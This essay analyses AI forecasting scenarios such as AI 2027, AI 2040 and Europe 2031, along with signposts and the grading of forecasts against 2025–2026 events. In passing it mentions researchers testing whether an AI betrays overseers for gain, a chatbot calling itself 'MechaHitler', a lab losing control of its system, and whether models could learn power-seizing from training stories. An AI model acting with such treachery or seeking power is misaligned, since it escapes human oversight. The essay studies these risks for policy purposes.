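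Writing a scenario can reveal that a plan depends on somebody acting against their incentives. Suppose a policy relies on an international agreement about AI safety. The countries that signed it would otherwise have been racing, so they are probably looking for ways to break out. A writer describing the agreement's second year must explain how one side would discover the other's secret data centre and how it would respond.

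Another weakness is that a policy may miss the main problem. The AI Futures Project's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, it can't tell whether the system shares its goals, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it stops. It is hard to write a next chapter in which the threat of a lawsuit solves this. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability could still help against other dangers, such as criminal misuse, if the courts keep working. The result of the test therefore depends on which danger the scenario contains, and people who disagree about which danger to include will disagree about the policy.

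Passing the test is a low bar. The AI Futures Project compares it to requiring a blueprint from a building firm. The blueprint doesn't win the firm the contract, but it makes unrealistic bids easier to spot. A skilled writer can also make a bad plan pass by inventing convenient events. For smaller policies, the AI Futures Project suggests starting from the future the writer expects and checking how much the story has to change before the policy makes a difference. A reader of the post objected that governments often act out of pride or on a whim. If so, a scenario in which everyone follows their incentives could be less realistic than one in which some leaders don't.

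The AI Futures Project applied the test to its own recommendation in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced on 9 July as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay it from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The powers deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence.

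Writing the story changed the team's plan. They wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had fully automated coding, but noticed that such an agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist yet. So they added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop it, and gave compliance checking a higher priority in their policy work. This is a good example of what scenario scrutiny can do, although it comes from the people who promote the method.

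The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends adopting Plan A and predicts what would happen if it were adopted. The project doesn't expect Plan A to be adopted, so a critic has to show that the deal would fail or do harm even if Washington and Beijing signed it.

In an early response to the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Csaba Tóth praised the detail but thought that the story left its political assumptions unstated. He argued that its politicians have, by 2028, accepted the AI safety community's view that AI policy can't be separated from competition with China. He also applied the AI Futures Project's own question about incentives to its plot. In the story, presidential candidates compete with increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. Tóth thought that an American government takeover of the AI companies would be more popular with voters than any of these, and he objected that the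 story leaves it out.

Another reader noticed a footnote in which world output grows by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, probably a slip for 200-fold. Even 200-fold growth would mean about 70% a year for ten years, in a world that has deliberately restricted AI and robots. A general argument for slowing down would not have included a number like this for readers to question.

### Europe 2031 and the cost of acting on false premises

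*Europe 2031*, published in June 2026, also uses one storyline to argue for a policy, but it describes what happens without a plan, rather than the plan in action as *AI 2040* does. Europe 2031's *About* page (2026) compares European AI policy to the early days of Covid. The story follows a young official at the European Commission and a friend who has moved to Silicon Valley to start a company. By 2031 the European economy is hollowed out, and American and Chinese buyers are making offers for its industry. Within days of publication, the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, an event the story had placed in 2029. This helped the scenario spread.

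The writers recommend that Europe have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2031. Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, calculated that Europe would have to go from about 2 gigawatts to 55, which would use some 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Europe would build this capacity largely with American cloud companies, in return for guaranteed access to the best American models, and would loosen its labour protections.

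Her main objection is that a government can make two mistakes here, and the story describes only one of them. A table like the ministry's makes this visible:

| | If the premises are true | If the premises are false |
|---|---|---|
| Europe builds at this scale | Europe can run the best models and has some bargaining power | Europe has wasted billions and depends even more on three American companies |
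| Europe does not | Europe suffers the collapse in the story | Europe can use cheaper or open models and keep its money for other things |

*Europe 2031* describes the bottom left cell in vivid detail, following two sympathetic characters through the collapse. It doesn't describe the top right cell, so readers get no comparable picture of half-empty data centres and a budget crisis.

Kaltheuner identifies five premises that must all hold. First, AI has to spread through society within years. Second, the leading models must keep a real and lasting advantage. Third, that advantage must be very profitable for the companies that own the models. Fourth, countries that use the models must gain more than they pay for them. Fifth, Europe must be able to succeed in robotics and industrial AI, where the American companies are already active. On the second premise, she cites an estimate by the research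 organisation Epoch AI that other models used to trail the leaders by as much as one to two years but now trail them by only three to four months.

She also finds a contradiction in the plot. Europe is supposed to secure its access through guarantees from Washington, but at the turning point Washington halves Europe's share of computing power because supply is short. A guarantee might not prevent such a cut. A second storyline in which Europe follows the advice could have revealed this problem.

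Maximilian Negele, one of the eight writers, had debated Kaltheuner four days before her essay appeared. Speaking only for himself, he agreed in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the story rests on assumptions and that Europe should prepare for other scenarios, including unlikely ones. He said the group deliberately chose a narrow focus because it had written policy papers without success and wanted to start a discussion about Europe's dependence.

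Negele also defended the recommendation, arguing that even if all models become equally good and cheap, a country's computing capacity will still limit how much it can use them. He added that if the data centres are in Europe, Europe could threaten to shut them down in a dispute. Kaltheuner answered that when models are cheap, the profits go to whoever owns the computing capacity, which in this plan would mostly be American companies.

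Negele's first argument is a good reason to build some capacity in Europe whatever happens, but it doesn't justify 55 gigawatts, which assumes demand will grow tenfold within five years. He also told Jahangir that the writers weren't asking for public money to pay for computing capacity. Yet the scenario, as Kaltheuner quotes it, calls for "public and private capital at a scale Europe has not attempted in peacetime". The public share may be meant for power lines and other infrastructure, but a reader could easily take it to include data centres.

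Kaltheuner's essay also doesn't estimate what Europe would lose by waiting if the premises turn out to be true. She shares the sense of urgency in *Europe 2031*, and she proposes measures that would help in several futures, such as rules that let customers switch between AI suppliers and public contracts that create demand for open models. These would reduce Europe's dependence, but it is unclear whether they would be enough in the future *Europe 2031* describes. Filling in all four cells of the table would require figures that neither side has published.

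*Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* makes a related complaint that the story leaves its assumptions implicit. Choosing a single theme also hid some of the writers' beliefs. In the story's FAQ, the group, which includes Juijn and Petropoulos, sees "a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong", in the worst case with human extinction. Negele said he would have liked to give such risks more space, but that the story worked better without them. A minister who tests a plan only against *Europe 2031* will find out whether the plan makes Europe less dependent, but not whether it makes AI safer.

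### Signposts and triggers

A staged plan works only if somebody knows when to begin the next stage. They can watch for a signpost, an event or value that indicates which scenario is coming about, but it helps only if it is informative enough to change the decision. Suppose the health ministry gives fast progress a 50% chance, which is below its 69% threshold for making the large investment. A signpost that appears in 80% of fast futures and 20% of slow ones would raise the chance to 80%, making the large investment the better choice on average, provided it is still as worthwhile when it starts later. A signpost that appears in 60% of fast futures and 40% of slow ones would raise the chance only to 60%, which is still below the threshold, so the ministry could ignore it.

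Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is still a long way off. One is an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own. The other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They warn against tying a fixed response to such indicators. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests that were meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of this. People disagree at the time about what a milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A government could still commit in advance to a review with a date and a named official, and leave the outcome open.

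Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on what a system can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Labour policy can respond to measured job losses and wages. But funding, retraining places and legislation take years to prepare, so the government has to have them ready before the losses appear.

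They suggest watching five areas, each tied to a question that experts dispute or to national security:

| Area | What it would help to settle | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Whether current methods are enough | Level with experts on some tests, well below them on others |
| Automation of AI research | How fast progress will become | Large reported gains in productivity, but people direct the research |
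| Economic value | How quickly AI will spread | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics |
| Cost of the largest training runs | Whether more computing power still pays | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Abilities that matter for security | Whether knowledge has become practical ability | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

Parts of this table were out of date by the autumn. AI systems had been well below experts on tests including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the test's hardest tier. The same month, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities.

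The trigger for software projects is harder to interpret. If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks, the time horizon has to reach 80 hours, but Sarma and colleagues don't give a success rate. At 50% success, METR's figure was about 12 hours in February 2026. With a doubling time of four to seven months, it would reach 80 hours between January and September 2027. At 80% success, the figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, and would reach 80 hours between the end of 2027 and early 2029 at the same rate of doubling. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a model could meet the trigger without anyone being able to confirm it.

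In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, people still supervise the work, and leading a task may not be the same as substantially automating it. The figure also describes only one company. Sarma and colleagues want the leading developers to agree on a standard measure, but note that each has reasons not to report first, since the numbers could help competitors or attract regulation.

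## Checking scenarios against events and revising them

A ministry can use the same signs to work out which future it is in and to judge the scenarios, but what counts as a good scenario depends on its form. Anyone can grade a storyline with dates and quantities item by item, though it would be unfair to expect all of it to come true. Kokotajlo (2021) set a more sensible standard in *What 2026 looks like*. He tried to write a future history for which he knew of no similarly detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. By that standard, a storyline succeeds if events turn out closer to it than to equally detailed rivals. Few people write such rivals, so graders can usually compare the storyline only with events.

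A set of scenarios without probabilities can't be wrong about likelihoods, but it fails if events fall outside its range or if it misleads the people who use it. The first failure is easy to avoid, because almost nothing falls outside a range that runs from stalled progress to superintelligence. It is harder to judge whether the set misled people. If progress stops, for example, a set that didn't include a plateau will have misled any department that relied on it, even if each of its scenarios was possible.

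### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to grade them on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, did this in February. They asked how fast AI was progressing relative to the story, and expressed the answer as a pace:

pace = progress made / progress predicted

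For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, was 72% at the start. In the story, it rose to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. It had risen 2.5 points instead of 13, about 19% of the predicted pace. At the end of the year, the best score was 81%, still below the mid-2025 prediction.

When a quantity grows by doubling, it makes more sense to measure progress in doublings than in absolute increases. Suppose a forecaster expects a time horizon to rise from 15 minutes to an hour, but it reaches only 30 minutes. It has doubled once instead of twice, which is 50% of the expected pace, although it has gained only a third of the expected minutes.

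Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall result was about 65%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was behind, at $500 billion in October, a level the story's leading company reached in June. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, but they estimated that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The giant training run for Agent-1 therefore seems not to have happened on schedule.

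The 65% grade depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They had a good reason to prefer the categories, since seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less informative than measures of ability.

They then used the pace to adjust the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

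One of the worst scores, 17%, was for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. In a comment on an outside review at the blog Second Thoughts, one of the story's writers said the score was low mostly because the AI Futures Project had changed its estimate of how large uplift was, rather than how fast it was growing. The project had made its original estimate before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

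A wrong starting estimate can distort the measured pace of progress. In a hypothetical case, a team believes that AI speeds up research by 20% and predicts that the figure will be 50% a year later. It then learns that the true starting figure was 5%. If the speed-up is 20% after a year, it has quadrupled, but its pace measured from the original estimate is zero. The speed-up is still below the predicted 50%, but the low score doesn't mean that it hardly grew.

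Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that most of *AI 2027*'s qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace. AI agents that could book a trip or order food appeared but struggled to attract users, as predicted. However, the top American company's lead was at most two months, not the predicted three to nine. Other predictions were hard to score. *AI 2027* predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened or insulted users. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded incidents that users provoked, but Grok's behaviour was only partly provoked. Some statements were already true at publication, so they deserve little credit. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's assessment also objected that nobody can grade claims about whether a model's goals are safe until something goes wrong.

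### Newer grades and what they changed

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Since the earlier grade of 65%, the team had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very low SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Removing old predictions makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but the two grades aren't directly comparable, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up.

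The team also reported that its biggest error was in forecasting a survey measure of how prominent AI is in public opinion, which had not moved. It wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure, because AI did seem much more prominent than a year earlier. The team may be right, but forecasters notice a bad measure more easily when it has counted against them, which is one reason to have somebody else grade the forecasts.

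The reviewer at Second Thoughts came from outside the project but used its scores, so there is no fully independent grade to compare with the team's. The reviewer also took 80% to be the score for revenue. The writer who replied pointed out that the figure was an average of revenue, which was ahead, and valuation, which was behind. By 24 November, the AI Futures Project had not posted a newer grade than August's.

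Grading changed the team's forecasts slightly. Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder one month earlier because a 75% pace implied mid-2027. In April 2025, one of Lifland's models had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, so he again added time to the new model's date, though less than before.

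### The story's version of 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues divided 2026 into three entries, which the forum user Manuel reposted with permission. The team judged the first two in August.

| Entry | In the story | By August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI automates much of the coding at the leading company | The team called the section "very on-point" | Hit |
| Early 2026 | Algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI | Estimates of the speed-up vary widely | Unclear |
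| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise AI research and concentrates its computing power | No sign of either | Miss |
| Mid-2026 | China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months behind | Hit |
| Mid-2026 | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Still a reasonable estimate, but a rough one | Plausible |
| Mid-2026 | The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Companies were not secure against current AI agents | Probably a miss |

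The two rows for early 2026 show how a storyline can be right about the subject but give a quantity that is wrong, or at least can't be verified. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them four times as productive at coding. A METR study found a speed-up of 4–20%, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo himself estimated a doubling. These figures all concern coding, whereas the story's 50% applies to algorithmic progress as a whole, which also depends on how many experiments the company's chips can run.

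The entry for late 2026 is less technical. The stock market has gained 30% over the year, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The Department of Defense quietly begins contracting directly with the leading company. The stock market figure will be easy to check on the last trading day of the year. "Turmoil" will be much harder to check, and a quiet contract may never become public.

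Two of the team's figures for the end of 2026 are easier to assess. One is annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company. The writer who commented at Second Thoughts said revenue was ahead of the prediction, by more than in February. The other is an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, which the team's original timelines model gives for the end of 2026 if a superhuman coder is to arrive in March 2027. METR's highest figure in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the time horizon would have to double more than five times in seven months, or about once every six weeks, to reach 120 hours by December.

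In February the time horizon had been at 1.04 times the pace of that same model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph on the story's website. The predicted curve gets steeper over time, so measurements can match it in February and fall far behind by December even if growth never slows. A good early score is therefore weak evidence for a story whose fastest changes come at the end.

### What 2026 Looks Like

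Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the best available check on his method, because almost all of the period it covers has passed. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He told Sun that the essay took him about two months of half-time work, whereas *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the earlier essay with its author. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, he expected companies to spend over $100 million on training a model by 2023. He also expected models to write notes to themselves before answering, and thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer. He described systems in which several AI agents check each other's work, and expected useful AI assistants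 to arrive in 2026. The essay also describes safety researchers testing whether an AI will betray them when it can gain by treachery, then arguing about the confusing results. This happened repeatedly in 2025.

His largest miss was AI propaganda. He expected it to grow so much that by 2026 political groups would use separate parts of the internet, each with its own technology. He now says he was basically wrong, though he is unsure how much influence automated accounts have. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse and most new factories were late. He expected AI assistants to become companions for playing video games, but they did not, because processing the images costs too much. Other events happened earlier than he predicted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024,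 and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025.

His technical predictions were more accurate than his predictions about politics, the media and factories. *AI 2027* has had a similar record so far, with a correct prediction about coding and an incorrect one about the Chinese government. This matters because its endings depend at least as much on politics as on technology.

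Selection also partly explains the essay's success. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop where other people wrote stories too, and nobody has graded those. If enough people write scenarios, one will look prophetic by luck, and that writer will get the attention. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so many specific hits, though, and Kokotajlo attributes them to having followed the field closely. He estimates that dozens of people could have done as well but were too busy building AI or trying to make it safe. When Collier asked how much the essay should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological changes, so he thought it might be harder to get right.

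### What the British government changed after three years

The British scenarios describe 2030, so events can't yet have fallen outside the range they cover. The 2026 update still checks them in a way, because the Government Office for Science had to decide how three years of evidence affected the 2023 scenarios.

| 2023 | 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Progress is slow but no longer a conclusive disappointment |
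| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, with the same scores for access, safety, use and cooperation |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Use rises from 3 to 5 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | The two become one story |
| – | Augmented Growth | A largely favourable future joins the set |

The Office added the axis for job losses but otherwise kept its uncertainties and most of its plots. It dropped the scenario in which AI disappoints outright and the one in which very capable AI spreads slowly.

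An official who compares the two editions could easily misread the two-point drop in the capability score from "Wild West" to Open Frontier. The scale also changed, so the lower score doesn't mean that the Office now expects less capable AI in such a world.

The update added a future with capable and well-managed AI, which the older edition lacked, but it no longer covers one in which AI stops improving in 2027. If that happened, the older edition would be the better guide, although the newer one draws on more evidence.

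### The OECD's classes against later measurements

The evidence behind the OECD's four classes stops in October 2025, when the 80% time horizon for software was 26 minutes. The first doubling takes seven months in every class, so the time horizon in all four is about 52 minutes in May 2026. METR's leading figure that month was 186 minutes. The table shows when each class would reach that figure under the OECD's rules. The last column gives the average doubling time that would take the time horizon from 186 minutes to the class's level for mid-2030.

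| Class | Reaches 3 hours 6 minutes | Doubling time needed from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Never | None, because the horizon is already above its final level |
| Progress slows | December 2027 | 27 months |
| Progress continues | June 2027 | 9.5 months |
| Progress accelerates | April 2027 | About 6 months or less |

Software AI was therefore about a year ahead of the fastest class. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. Lifland and Kokotajlo had to adjust their grade for the same change. But even if the new tasks alone had raised GPT-5's score by half, the May figure would still be more than twice the maximum for any class.

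The OECD's "progress stalls" scenario, as defined, is no longer tenable for software, because AI has already passed the level at which the scenario had it stopping. A plateau could still begin tomorrow, but at a higher level. "Progress slows" has become hard to sustain, since doublings would have to average 27 months, compared with roughly four months recently. Even "progress continues" would now require a slower pace than the seven-month doublings it assumes. The four classes still describe possible shapes for the curve, but they all need a later starting point.

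This applies only to software, because METR's figures don't cover tasks such as driving. For a ministry concerned with transport or social care, all four classes may still be open.

### How fast AI scenarios go out of date

The OECD's starting figures were out of date within seven months of the last evidence and three months after publication. The British list of uncertainties has lasted three years with one change. Figures go out of date fastest, followed by judgements about which outcomes are likely, and the questions behind the scenarios last longest. A publisher can therefore update the figures every few months without writing new stories.

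Forecasts can also move back and forth. The AI Futures Project's expected dates for the main milestones moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier by August 2026. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030, but argue that such a difference has little effect on what governments should do. They put more weight on the fact that informed estimates have moved from mid-century to the near term over five years. Their argument holds for slow investments such as training experts in AI evaluation, but the three years matter to a minister deciding whether a rule takes effect in 2027 or 2030.

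If writers overwrite a scenario when they revise it, they can make the original impossible to check against events. Kokotajlo and colleagues left the text of *AI 2027* in place and added a dated note, so readers can still see what it predicted. Changes of definition are harder to follow. The project now forecasts the arrival of an automated coder instead of the more demanding superhuman coder, so an earlier date for the new milestone wouldn't necessarily mean the team expects faster progress.

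### When a scenario changes what happens

In *AI 2027*, China steals a leading American model in February 2027. Suppose the chance of such a theft is 60% if companies do nothing and 20% if they improve their security. If companies improve their security because of the scenario, there is an 80% chance that no theft occurs, and the scenario would then look wrong even though its warning may have prevented the theft.

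Any forecaster whose disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it, so graders should ask for evidence that somebody heeded the warning. In this case, they can check whether companies reached the level of security that the story describes for mid-2026. The AI Futures Project concluded in August that the leading companies probably had not, although their protection of the models themselves might be better. If security never reaches that level and nobody steals a model in 2027, security would be a poor explanation for the lack of theft.

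Sarma and colleagues give a broader account of how forecasts influence what they predict. Forecasts of fast progress attract money and talent, which can speed up development, but they can also make regulation seem urgent. Forecasts of slow progress can reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growing power of computer chips and became a target for the industry because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

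Sarma and colleagues don't think this is necessarily bad. A shared timeline can help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation, much as chip companies used Moore's law to plan together. The danger is that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles, so they may all make the same mistake and their expectations may then reinforce it. Agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems if people are working to make those forecasts come true.

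One worry about *AI 2027* is that a story about a race could speed one up. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo said he sometimes loses sleep over this. He expects AI companies to use the story to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety by pointing to China or to less careful competitors. In defence of the story, he argues that companies would do the same without it, because they are looking for reasons to do what they already want, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. He compared keeping quiet to sitting silently on a bus headed for a cliff for fear that the driver would accelerate.

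The first defence is plausible for companies that were racing before April 2025, but weaker for officials, who may have had no view on AI until they read the story. The bus comparison also leaves out rival drivers. A driver who believes that a rival will get there first, and that the winner will control the road, may accelerate after hearing about the cliff. Neither Kokotajlo nor his critics have data on which reaction is more common.

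Sun also asked whether AI models might learn to seize power from stories like *AI 2027* in their training data. Kokotajlo was less concerned about this. He thought companies should remove such stories, but that a system that was safe only because they were missing would be too fragile to trust.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Such intervention therefore can't make the forecasts wrong, but it would prevent anyone from scoring them directly. The British sets, which are policy-off, have the same problem. The AI Futures Project has itself proposed regulation to pace the leading American developers, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. If Congress adopts such rules and progress slows, graders will have to estimate how fast AI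 would have developed without them.
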